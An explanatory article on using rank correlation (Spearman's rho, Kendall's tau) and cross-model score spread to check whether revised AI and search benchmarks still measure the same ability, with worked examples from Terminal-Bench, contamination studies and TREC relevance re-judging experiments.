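# Using Rank Correlation and Cross-Model Spread to Check Whether a Benchmark Still Measures the Same Ability

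## The two statistics and how they are computed

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for measuring how well AI models can do something, such as repairing software or solving mathematics problems. A model's score is normally its average mark over the tasks. If each task is pass or fail, that average is the percentage of tasks the model passed.

Maintainers repair broken benchmark tasks, researchers reword questions that models may have memorised, and others cut a thousand questions down to a hundred to save money on compute. Each change produces a perturbed benchmark, meaning a changed version that should test the same ability as the original.

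Terminal-Bench, a recent case, consists of 89 tasks that an AI agent (a model plus the software through which it acts) has to carry out at the command line. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of version 2.0, found defects in 28 tasks, and the repaired tasks were released as version 2.1. According to the release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026), eight tasks had resource limits too tight for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. In another task, the instructions specified one database language but the tests checked for another. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points.

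Someone who had been choosing agents by the old scores now has two sets of scores that disagree, and has to decide whether the new set still measures the same ability. They can't tell from the size of the change, because removing broken tasks would raise scores, but so would making the benchmark test something easier.

Two quick checks are common, partly because they need only the scores. Both start from a panel, a set of models scored on both versions of the benchmark. One check, rank correlation, compares the order of the models on the two versions, and the other, cross-model spread, compares how far apart their scores are.

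### Comparing the order

The usual measure of agreement in order is Spearman's rho. To compute it, rank the panel by score on the original benchmark, rank it again by score on the perturbed one, and take the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns of ranks. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, so

rho = cov(a, b) / (sd(a) × sd(b))

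where a and b are the models' ranks on the two versions. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give something near 0.

This check uses ranks instead of raw scores because a harder version of a test may lower weak models' scores more than strong models' scores, or bring the strong models' scores closer together. Pearson's correlation on the raw scores then drops a little even if the models stay in the same order, while rho stays at exactly 1.

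When no two models tie, a shortcut gives the same answer. Let d be the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models:

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The shortcut formula works because untied ranks are always the numbers 1 to n in some order. Both columns therefore have the same variance, (n² − 1)/12, and the average of d² equals twice that variance minus twice the covariance. Rearranging gives the formula. It can also be used to recover the sum of the squared rank differences from a published rho, which makes the figure easier to picture. *Benchmarks as Software* reports a rho of 0.958 for the 19 agents on Terminal-Bench. Assuming no ties, the squared rank differences must add up to 48, roughly what would result if a typical agent moved by a place and a half.

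The shortcut is inaccurate when models tie, because tied ranks vary less than the numbers 1 to n. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention of giving tied models the average of the places they occupy and then applying the full correlation formula. Suppose the top four of five models all reach 100% on the perturbed version. Each of them gets rank 2.5 and the last model gets rank 5. The shortcut gives 0.75 and the full formula gives 0.71. One tied pair in a long list hardly changes the result, but models tie easily on short benchmarks, since a single run through 89 pass-or-fail tasks has only 90 possible scores.

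Many studies report Kendall's tau instead. Tau comes from counting pairs of models. If the two versions put a pair in the same order, the pair is concordant, and if they put it in opposite orders it is discordant. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Tau has a plainer reading than rho. As Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, note, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.80 means that one pair in ten has swapped. Ties need care here too. A tied pair counts as neither concordant nor discordant, so with ties the plain formula can no longer reach 1, and a common variant called tau-b adjusts the denominator to compensate. With four of five models tied as above, plain tau is 0.40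 and tau-b is 0.63.

A tau of 0.8 and a rho of 0.8 represent different amounts of agreement. In *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) give a general formula that covers both. It assigns each pair of models a number on each version and correlates those numbers. For rho, the number is the difference between the two models' ranks, while for tau it is only the sign of that difference. Moving one model a long way therefore lowers rho more than several small swaps do, even when the number of swapped pairs is the same. With five models, swapping first with second and fourth with fifth gives a tau of 0.60 and a rho of 0.80. Moving the third model up to first also swaps two pairs, so tau is again 0.60, but rho falls to 0.70.

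Tau is usually lower than rho on the same data. If the scores on the two versions follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation r, the expected tau is (2/π) arcsin(r), and the expected rho in a large panel is (6/π) arcsin(r/2). For r = 0.9, these formulas give a tau of 0.71 and a rho of 0.89. They describe averages under the normality assumption, so they cannot convert a single published value exactly. By the inequalities that Xu and colleagues collect, a tau of 0.80 in a large panel is compatible with any rho between 0.70 and 0.98.

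The difference matters most for rules of thumb. *Benchmark^2* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses tau to compare the rankings from different benchmarks and classes anything above 0.7 as high consistency. Under the normal assumption, the matching rho is about 0.88. A reader who applied the 0.7 threshold to rho would accept a tau as low as roughly 0.51, which is only moderate on the same scale.

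### Comparing the distances

The second check uses the cross-model standard deviation, or spread for short. It is the standard deviation of the models' scores on one version of the benchmark:

s = √( Σ(x − x̄)² / (n − 1) )

Here x is a model's score, x̄ is the panel's average score, and s is in percentage points. The spread ratio is the spread on the perturbed benchmark divided by the spread on the original. A ratio below 1 means the perturbed benchmark has compressed the differences between models, and a ratio above 1 means it has enlarged them. Zhu and colleagues, who use the ratio to judge benchmarks generated by AI agents, divide by n rather than the n − 1 in the formula above. This doesn't affect the ratio, because both spreads change by the same factor.

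The divisor cancels only if the same models are tested on both versions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends a fixed set of models for this kind of comparison. The more important reason to fix the set is that adding or dropping one very weak model can change the spread a great deal, even if the benchmark stays the same.

There are other ways to measure spread. The same paper's preferred measure is the average gap between all pairs of models, chosen because it is easier to interpret. Qian and colleagues divide the standard deviation by the average score, then multiply by a factor that grows with the share of model pairs more than two points apart. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) divide the gap between the best and worst models by the average score. Dividing by the average makes tasks with different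 scales comparable, but it can also reverse the conclusion about a perturbed benchmark, as the worked example below shows.

A more serious mistake is to confuse the spread across models with another standard deviation that appears in many of the same papers, the one computed over repeated runs of a single model. A model's score on a benchmark varies from run to run because most models choose their words partly at random. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and changing it changes the random choices made in training a model or sampling its answers. The standard deviation over repeated runs measures how much one model's score varies, not how far it is from any other model's score.

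Run-to-run variation tends to be small. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for hardware-design code, ran each of three Anthropic models three times and reports standard deviations of 0.73, 1.85 and 2.53 points on a 100-point scale. *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of counting objects in images, reports a range over three repeats of 0.19 to 2.47 points, depending on the model and the condition. Those repeats were fresh draws at each model's own settings, not a controlled sweep over seeds, so "run-to-run" can mean more than one thing. A table entry of "std 2.5" might describe a steady benchmark on which one model's score varies by 2.5 points between runs, or a nearly useless benchmark on which all the models score within a few points of each other.

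It is often useful to measure both spread and noise. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for classifying brain-imaging signals, divides the standard deviation across models by the variation that remains between test portions of the data after removing the average differences between models and between portions. Heineman and colleagues built a similar ratio for language models. Their noise term is the variation in a single model's score over the last few saved versions from its training run, computed with the divisor n − 1. They checked how well small models trained on 25 different datasets predicted the ranking of larger models trained on the same data. Spread and noise each correlated poorly with the success of those predictions, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it.

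### Five models by hand

Suppose five models have the following scores, in percent, on an original benchmark and on a perturbed version.

| Model | Original | Rank | Perturbed | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 1 | 70 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 74 | 2 | 66 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 66 | 3 | 55 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| D | 58 | 4 | 57 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2 and there are no ties, so rho = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. Five models make ten pairs. Nine pairs keep their order and one, C and D, swaps, so tau = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80.

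The original scores average 66. Their deviations are 16, 8, 0, −8 and −16, and the squares add up to 640. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a spread of 12.6 points. The perturbed scores average 57.6 and their squared deviations add up to 541.2, which gives a spread of 11.6 points. The spread ratio is 11.6/12.6, or 0.92.

On these figures, the models score 8.4 points lower on average on the perturbed version, their ranking is almost unchanged, and their scores are slightly less spread out. With only five models, the confidence intervals for all three results would be wide.

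Whether the new version separates the models better or worse depends on the measure used. The average gap between pairs falls from 16 points to 14.2, and the standard deviation also falls. But the standard deviation divided by the average score rises from 0.19 to 0.20, because the average has dropped proportionally more than the standard deviation. A study that used this relative measure would report that the new version separates the models a little better.

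The spread ratio also depends on which models are in the panel. If model E had no score on the perturbed version, dividing the spread of the other four scores by the original spread of all five would give a ratio of 0.57 instead of 0.92, even though no score had changed.

The swap between C and D accounts for the whole loss in rho. *DecoyCount* treats two single runs as distinguishable only if they differ by about 1.96 × √2 times the run-to-run standard deviation, which is 5.5 points when the standard deviation is 2 points. C led D by 8 points on the original and trails by 2 on the perturbed version, so a second run could easily restore their original order.

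### What each number leaves out

The size of the gaps between models does not affect rho. If the perturbed scores had been 52, 51, 50, 49 and 48, rho and tau would both be 1, but the spread ratio would be 0.125, with only one point between adjacent models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a study of shortening 70 benchmarks, found an average rho of 0.93 with only a fifth of the items left. It notes that such a value does not guarantee small errors in the scores, and it evaluates the shortened versions mainly by those errors.

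The spread does not depend on which model has which score. If A and E swap scores, and B and D do too, the spread ratio is exactly 1 while rho is −1. Real data can come close to this. Zhu and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.985 and a rho of 0.19 on one generated benchmark. Neither statistic detects a uniform shift. If every model lost ten points, rho and the spread ratio would both be 1, so the change in the average score has to be reported alongside them.

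## What a change in either number can mean

Rho and the spread ratio both describe a scatter plot in which each model is a point, with its original score x on the horizontal axis and its perturbed score y on the vertical axis. A straight line through the points splits every new score into parts:

y = a + b·x + e

Here a is a shift common to all the models, and b widens or narrows the gaps between them. The last term, e, is a change specific to one model, shown by how far its point lies above or below the line.

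### Splitting the change into parts

Least squares, the usual way to fit such a line, chooses a and b so that the squared values of e add up to as little as possible. The slope that does this is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. That covariance equals r × sd(x) × sd(y), where r is Pearson's correlation, so

b = r × sd(y)/sd(x)

which is Pearson's correlation times the spread ratio. Least squares also leaves e uncorrelated with x, and the variances therefore add:

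sd(y)² = b² × sd(x)² + sd(e)²

Since b × sd(x) equals r × sd(y), the size of the model-specific part is

sd(e) = sd(y) × √(1 − r²)

A spread ratio alone combines the shrinkage of the old gaps with the spread added by model-specific changes. If b is 0.6, the old gaps have shrunk by 40%, but the ratio is still 1 when the model-specific changes have a standard deviation of 0.8 times the original spread. The generated benchmark on which Zhu and colleagues found a ratio of 0.985 and a rho of 0.19 is an extreme case. Using rho in place of r gives a b of about 0.19, so the original gaps shrank to less than a fifth of their size and nearly all the spread on the new test came from other sources.

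In the five-model example, r is 0.94 and the spread ratio is 0.92, so b is 0.86. The model-specific part has a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Model D lies 6.3 points above the line, E lies 3.8 below it and C 2.6 below, while A and B are within 1.5 points of it. These distances show that C and D changed places mostly because D did better than its old score predicted, which the ranks alone can't show.

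The intercept a is the predicted new score of a model that scored zero on the original, and it is easily mistaken for the average change. In the example, a is 0.7, but the average fell by 8.4 points. The average changes by a + (b − 1) × x̄, which here is 0.7 − 9.1. The fall comes from the part proportional to the original score, so strong models lose more points than weak ones.

Image-recognition researchers already use this decomposition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call e a model's "effective robustness", meaning its accuracy on a changed test beyond what its accuracy on the standard test predicts. They fitted the line only to 78 ordinary models, then measured specially trained models against it. It makes sense to leave suspect models on a panel out of the fit in the same way, because including one would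 shift the line towards it and make its deviation look smaller.

### When only rho is available

The formulas need Pearson's r, but many papers report only rho. For normally distributed scores in a large panel, using rho instead makes little difference. De Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, put the largest possible difference at 0.018. The difference is larger in small panels; with a true r of 0.8 and five data points, they calculate an average r of 0.75 and an average rho of 0.69. Outliers and heavy-tailed scores increase the difference further. In the five-model example, using the rho of 0.90 in place of r gives a b of 0.83 instead of 0.86, and a model-specific part of 5.1 points instead of 4.0.

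Curvature causes a different problem, because the equation counts any bend in the points as model-specific change, even if the models' ranking hasn't changed. Plots of percentage scores often curve because the scores can't go below 0 or above 100. Taori and colleagues reduce the effect by fitting the line to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the accuracy. This transformation stretches both ends of the scale.

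A single line does not fit the results on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because ResNet-50 had misclassified them. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, while stronger ones improve steeply, so the points bend sharply and researchers fitted two lines to them. The plot is worth checking for such a bend before relying on b.

### Random failures and uniform drops

A benchmark can lose a tenth of its spread while still testing the same ability. If a fault in the testing software makes a random 10% of items fail, whatever the model answered, a model that would have passed x% of the items now passes 0.9x% on average. Original scores of 82, 74, 66, 58 and 50 become 73.8, 66.6, 59.4, 52.2 and 45.0. Each gap of 8 points shrinks to 7.2, and the spread falls from 12.6 to 11.4, a ratio of 0.9. These expected scores stay in the same order.

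In a single run, chance can change scores by different amounts for different models. If the failures occur separately for each model, they add a standard deviation of about 2.4 points to model C's score on a test of 100 items and 0.8 points on a test of 1,000. If the test were multiple-choice with four options and the fault produced random guesses, each model would regain 2.5 points on average, so a would be 2.5 and b would stay at 0.9.

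Infrastructure errors are common in tests of AI agents. In the Terminal-Bench data behind *Benchmarks as Software*, about 27% of the upstream trials failed because of errors such as crashed sandboxes and interrupted connections. The audit removed these trials before analyzing how the agents failed. If the audit had counted them as failed tasks, and the errors had affected all agents equally, every expected score and the spread would have been 0.73 times as large.

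Equal failure rates are a strong assumption, though. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that malformed output made up 30% of one small Llama model's failures, 7% of a larger Llama model's and under 1% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. When weak models fail more often for reasons like this, the fault widens the gaps between models' scores instead of narrowing them.

A uniform drop changes neither number, however large it is, and appears only in the intercept. If every model in the example loses 30 points, the average falls from 66 to 36, b is 1 and a is −30. If each model instead lost the same proportion of its score and the average still fell to 36, the spread ratio would be 0.55.

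Subtracting 60 points from each score, with a floor at zero, leaves 22, 14, 6, 0 and 0, which gives a rho of 0.97 and a spread ratio of 0.75. Random failures on a quarter of the items could produce similar figures, but the individual scores rule that out. Random failures would shrink all gaps in the same proportion, whereas here the gaps at the top are still 8 points and the gap at the bottom has vanished.

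### A table of readings

The table lists some possible causes of each combination of the two numbers. "Stable" means that the ranks change about as little as they would if the panel retook the unchanged benchmark. This limit on stability is known as the noise ceiling.

| Ranks | Spread | Fitted line | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Unchanged | b near 1, e small | A uniform change in difficulty; leaked test items that had helped every model equally; a different ability on which the same models lead |
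| Stable | Smaller | b below 1, e small | Random failures; a floor or ceiling; added items that all models pass or all models fail |
| Stable | Larger | b above 1, e small | Repair of items that used to fail at random; removal of a floor or ceiling; a second ability on which strong models are also ahead |
| Unstable | Smaller | b well below 1, e large beside the gaps that remain | A floor or ceiling that leaves the order to noise; random failures on a short test; removal of leaked items that had lifted a few leaders |
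| Unstable | Not smaller | e large, b can vary | A second ability; contamination of some models; a format that some models mishandle; noise |

*The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the third row. It reports two sets of marks for five AI systems' solutions to International Linguistics Olympiad problems, one from an automatic comparison with the official answers and one from the olympiad's jury. Both put the systems in the same order, but the automatic scores ran from 14.6 to 75.1 and the jury's from 2.5 to 79.5. A line fitted to the five pairs, with the automatic score as x, has a slope b of 1.34 and an intercept a of about −20, and the model-specific part is only 3.7 points.

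The wider gaps have two causes, which the slope can't separate. The automatic score gives partial credit for overlapping strings of characters, which a weak system can earn by copying words from the question, so the score has something like a floor. The jury also marked the explanations of the grammatical rules, which the automatic score ignored, and explaining rules may be a separate ability.

Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, appears in several rows because its effect depends on which models it helps. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, distinguish a uniform part, which raises all scores together, from a differential part, which favours some models. They ranked 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.997. This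 is good evidence against large differences in contamination between those models, but it is not evidence about contamination they all share.

Rho can also stay high despite a fair amount of differential contamination if the models in the panel are very unequal. When Xiao and Cheng simulated an advantage for half the models on half the items, the advantage had to reach about 16 percentage points before the rank correlation fell below 0.97. Individual models can still move many places in the ranking. Two models deliberately trained on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell 10 and 17 places when tested on paraphrased versions of the questions.

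Answer format can distort results in a similar way. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) graded 36 models by strict pattern-matching and compared the results with judgements of whether each answer was correct. On multiple-choice tests, pattern-matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places on average, while Gemma-3 4B lost no points and rose 6 places. Treating the strict scores as a measure of knowledge would have badly underrated Qwen-3 32B.

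But ranks can be unstable even when scores change little. On *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, some models moved by as many as 10 places on one metric when the prompt changed. Scores in the middle of the table were so close that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move a model several places. On the benchmark's overall score, the typical model varied by 0.034 across prompts, compared with differences of 0.242 across models. Calculating sd(e) guards against overreacting to rank changes like these, because it gives the model-specific change in points rather than places.

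### Evidence that separates the causes

None of the rows establishes construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The two numbers also don't show which version is the better test. Swapping x and y leaves the correlation unchanged and inverts the spread ratio, so the numbers can't distinguish a new version that compresses the differences between models from an old version that exaggerates them.

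Item-level answers narrow down the causes most directly. If the failures are random, the lost items should be largely unrelated to difficulty and should differ between models. If the losses come from a second ability, they should be concentrated in the items that require it. Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3 70B both fall below the line in a plot of total scores, but their item-level answers show different causes. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points under strict grading, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues traced only 0.5 of them to answers the program could not extract and the other 23.3 to answers it extracted but wrongly rejected. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics, 29.0 of them because extraction failed.

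Totals can also hide changes that cancel out. The jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a total 4.4 points above its automatic score in the linguistics contest, but the difference on each of the five problems ranged from −5.5 to +6.8.

Comparing items also requires a baseline. Xiao and Cheng report that paraphrasing HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, lowered even clean models' scores by about 21 points, as much as it lowered those of deliberately contaminated models. They subtracted the clean models' drop to isolate the effect of contamination. Their comparison still missed models trained on the paraphrases, which they detected only with newly written questions.

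A repeat run can test for noise, which can produce a slope below 1 even if the benchmark hasn't changed. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives the standard result that noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. Reliability is the share of the variance between scores that reflects real differences. If it is 0.9 on both occasions, a second run of the same benchmark has an expected r of about 0.9 and a spread ratio of about 1, so b is about 0.9. Random failures on 10% of items give the same b, but with an r near 1 and a ratio of 0.9. In the five-model example, run-to-run noise of 2 points in each score would by itself produce model-specific changes of about 2.6 points, which would account for a little under half the observed variance of e.

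A repeated test has to vary whatever causes the noise. Li and Ni repeated each test under 16 combinations of wording and answer order, because the models they tested give identical answers to an identical prompt. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without solved examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 points with two examples. Averaged over the 16 combinations, both gaps were clearly different from zero, so noise did not explain the reversal.

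Llama's accuracy had fallen from 88.5% to 67.7% because of the layout of the prompt, not because it learned badly from examples. The repeats could not show this. Li and Ni then presented the same two examples as earlier turns of the conversation instead of as text before the question. With the answer options in their original order, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%, while that of another model, Falcon3-3B, barely changed.

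Deciding which version is the better test requires a measure from outside both. In the linguistics contest, the jury's scores served this purpose, because its members mark human contestants by the same rubrics. Compared with the jury's scores, the automatic scores were too high for the weak systems and slightly too low for the strong ones. The perfect agreement in rank order is less informative than it looks, since systems with jury scores as far apart as 2.5 and 79.5 would probably keep their order on many other tests of reasoning.

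## Search test collections judged again by new assessors

Assessors' judgments are a useful outside measure only if other assessors would give similar ones. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have long checked whether they do. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists comparisons going back to 1968.

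A search benchmark, called a test collection, has a fixed set of documents, a set of search requests called topics, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. A search system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic and scores higher when the relevant ones appear nearer the top. The assessors who make the judgments often disagree because they have to guess what the searcher wanted. If scores depend on one assessor's guesses, the ranking of the systems might too.

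Checking this means paying for a second set of judgments. Many collections come from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, says that judging for a typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks.

### Voorhees's experiment

The best-known check, Voorhees's *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), used the TREC-4 and TREC-6 collections. For each TREC-4 topic, one primary assessor had judged a pool of documents merged from the top results of many systems. Two secondary assessors then judged a sample from the pool. According to Parry and colleagues, the sample held up to 200 documents that the primary assessor had called relevant and 200 that assessor had rejected. NIST's *Experiment 1*, a slide from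 a talk on the study, gives a total of 14 assessors. For TREC-6, Voorhees compared NIST's assessors with a group at the University of Waterloo.

Each TREC-4 topic now had three sets of judgments, none more correct than the others. Choosing one set per topic for 48 topics gives 3^48 possible versions of the collection, about 8 × 10^22. According to class notes on the paper, *26-Sep Voorhees* (2013), Voorhees sampled 100,000 of them and re-ranked the systems on each by mean average precision (MAP). Average precision for one topic is calculated by finding the share of results that are relevant, counting from the top of the ranking down to each relevant document, and then averaging those shares. MAP is the mean over all topics. Each sampled version is a perturbed benchmark that differs only in its relevance judgments.

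The assessors disagreed a great deal about which documents were relevant. Parry and colleagues report an overlap of 0.36 for the study, where overlap is the number of documents that assessors agree are relevant divided by the number that at least one of them considers relevant. The system rankings still changed little. Parry and colleagues give a Kendall's tau of 0.890 between them, and a NIST slide, *Consistency*, gives a higher mean tau of 0.938. These values mean that only 3% to 6% of the pairs of systems changed order.

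Tau is an average over all pairs of systems, including many that no plausible change of assessor could reverse. Voorhees therefore also calculated a swap probability for each pair. For systems A and B, this is the number of sampled versions won by whichever system wins less often, divided by the total number of versions. If A wins in 97,000 of 100,000 versions and B wins in the rest, the swap probability is 0.03. The maximum is 0.5, where the choice of assessor is equally likely to favor either system. Plotting this probability against the difference between the two systems' scores shows how big a lead has to be before new assessors are unlikely to overturn it, which is more useful than tau for choosing between two particular systems.

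NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* offers two reasons for the stable rankings. One is averaging over topics, which kept the rankings highly correlated even with only 25 topics. The other is that most topics have a core of documents that all the assessors consider relevant, and search systems tend to rank these above the doubtful ones. Disagreement about the doubtful documents then lowers all the systems' scores by similar amounts.

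A later result fits this explanation. Voorhees (2001), in *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, tried scoring systems only by the best page for each topic. Assessors often chose different best pages, and the results varied widely from one assessor to another. With only one page per topic, there was no core of agreed pages to keep the scores stable.

In a set of lecture slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees warns that a system's absolute score changes when the assessor changes, and that only comparisons within one collection are meaningful.

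### How 0.9 became a pass mark

A popular rule of thumb treats two rankings with a tau of 0.9 or more as effectively equivalent. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) traces the rule to Voorhees's 2001 paper. The rule is sensible because, if replacing the assessors can by itself lower tau to about 0.9, a change to the collection that keeps tau above 0.9 does no more harm than the disagreement among assessors that the field already tolerates.

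A Kendall's tau of 0.9 is a noise ceiling for particular TREC collections and the systems that took part in them. Other researchers then applied it to new scoring measures and cheaper ways of judging, often with different systems. *Problems with Kendall's Tau* (Sanderson and Soboroff, 2007) found that decisions based on such thresholds were less reliable than people had assumed, because tau depends on the range of the systems' scores. A set of systems ranging from very bad to very good easily gets a high tau, while a set of similar systems may fall below 0.9 because of differences too small to matter.

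One alternative is to estimate a ceiling for each collection. Urbano and Marrero (2016) propose ways to estimate the expected tau between systems' observed scores on a test collection and their true average scores, which nobody can observe directly.

Yilmaz and colleagues found a different weakness in tau. A swap at the bottom of the table lowers it as much as a swap at the top. They scored the systems from TREC-8 (1999) using judgments for only the first six results of each system, then compared the ranking with the one from the full judgments. Tau was 0.898 over all the systems, close enough to 0.9 that many people would have accepted the smaller set of judgments. Among the ten best systems it was 0.156, so 19 of the 45 pairs were in the wrong order. Among the ten worst it was 0.909. With only the first result judged, tau was still 0.733 overall, but it was −0.378 among the ten best systems,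 which means their order was closer to reversed than to correct.

They proposed a version of tau, called AP correlation, that gives more weight to errors near the top:

tau_AP = (2/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

The sum runs from place 2 to place n in the ranking under test. C(i) is the number of systems correctly ranked above the system in place i. Each C(i) is divided by the number of systems above place i. That number is small near the top, so an error there has a large effect.

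Their paper has an example with eight systems whose correct order is 1 to 8. One method ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Both rankings put five of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, so tau is 0.64 for both. AP correlation is only 0.24 for the first ranking, whose errors are among the best four systems, but 0.77 for the second, whose errors are among the worst four. Anyone using a benchmark to pick the best model would want the second ranking.

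### A modern collection judged again

Since Voorhees's experiment, neural networks have come to do much of the ranking in search, and newer test collections often have shorter documents and no written description of what the searcher wanted. Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of these collections, TREC Deep Learning 2019, which has 43 topics taken from Bing queries and about 8.8 million short passages. The original assessors graded passages on a four-point scale from non-relevant to perfectly relevant.

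Two new annotators from a group of eight information-retrieval academics judged each topic. They graded every passage that the original assessor had considered at least related to the topic, plus a sample of those graded non-relevant, for a total of about 1,125 passages per annotator. They knew that others had judged the passages before but did not see the old grades.

The overlap between old and new judgments was only 0.15 on the four-point scale. Merging the grades into relevant and non-relevant raised it to between 0.45 and 0.48, similar to what Voorhees found. Much of the apparent decline therefore came from asking for finer distinctions. The two new annotators agreed with each other much more than with the original assessor, with overlaps of 0.42 to 0.63 on the full scale. Agreement seems to have depended on working under the same instructions as well as on personal opinion.

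Some queries were ambiguous. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined the searcher as a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other annotator, who imagined someone with medical knowledge looking only for the link between the two conditions, rejected nearly every passage.

The systems' scores were in nDCG@10, which sums the relevance grades of the first ten results, giving less weight to lower places, and divides by the total for the best possible order. Parry and colleagues sampled 10,000 combinations of old and new judgments and found an average tau of 0.897 and rho of 0.977 with the original ranking. With only the new annotators' judgments, tau was 0.879 and rho was 0.972. The first pair is slightly higher partly because the samples include some of the original judgments.

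Voorhees's main result therefore holds for a very different collection. But both values of tau are just below 0.9, so if the rule of thumb is applied strictly, the same collection judged by other competent people would not count as equivalent to the original.

### Crowding at the top

Parry and colleagues suspected that years of reusing test collections had fitted search systems to the original assessors' opinions. Researchers keep designs that score well on a popular collection and train new models to imitate older ones that scored well. A system that had benefited from this should fall in the ranking when new assessors judge the results.

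RankGPT, which uses an OpenAI model to reorder the results of a simpler search, fell significantly in the ranking when it used GPT-4o on results from BM25, a word-matching formula. Models that compare several passages at once using a smaller neural network generally fell too, while many older word-matching systems hardly moved. According to the swap probabilities, two systems with a large difference in score were most likely to change places when one was based on a large language model and the other on another kind of neural network.

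Overfitting is not the only explanation for this. GPT-4o's rank was more stable when it reordered results from ColBERT, a neural search system. Parry and colleagues think the most likely cause is a bias towards passages already near the top of the list the model receives, which is a weakness in the model rather than the judgments. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often moved up the ranking, which is the opposite of what we would expect from overfitting.

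Their evidence that the collection is nearing the end of its usefulness is stronger. They treated the new annotators as search systems, ranking the passages by the annotators' grades and scoring that ranking against the original judgments. Averaging the two annotators' grades gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81 ± 0.05. RankZephyr and RankGPT score within that margin, at 0.78 to 0.80, when they rerank good enough search results.

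To score far above 0.81, a system would have to predict the original assessor's reading of an ambiguous query better than two other people reading the same passages could. That would be an odd goal for a search engine, since its next user may mean something else. The limit is approximate, because taking the higher of the two annotators' grades gives 0.79 and taking the lower gives 0.76. Averaging over more people might raise it. But the leading systems are already so close to it that a gain of one or two points is weak evidence of which is better.

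A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer be used to distinguish the best systems. A tau of 0.897 doesn't reveal saturation, because most of the pairs used to calculate it include at least one older or weaker system. The spread across the whole panel wouldn't reveal it either, because the weak systems keep the spread wide. Both checks have to be repeated on the leading systems alone to detect saturation.

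The problem also depends on what the score measures. Among the documents the annotators had judged, the two leading systems placed 67% of the relevant ones in their first 100 results, compared with 86% for a ranking by the averaged human grades. The same collection can still measure progress in finding all the relevant documents, even if it can measure little further progress in the first ten results.

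### An old collection with new systems

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, report a much higher tau for TREC-8, but they were testing for a different problem. Nobody had judged all of the collection's roughly 525,000 documents for every topic, and the scoring treats unjudged documents as non-relevant. Neural systems might therefore get no credit for relevant documents that the systems of 1999 had missed.

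Voorhees and colleagues ran three neural systems and two word-matching systems on the collection. They pooled the top results with those of 52 old submissions that had not contributed to the original pools. New assessors judged the 3,842 previously unjudged documents and found 158 relevant ones. With these added to the original judgments, the new ranking of all 134 runs by MAP had a tau of 0.993 with the original ranking, meaning that about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs swapped order.

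TREC-8 isn't necessarily a steadier collection than Deep Learning 2019. Its original judgments stayed in place, and the 158 additions were added to 4,728 documents already marked relevant. The new assessors had also looked through the old judgments to see how their predecessors had applied the topic. Voorhees and colleagues note that a change of assessors makes larger differences than the ones they found.

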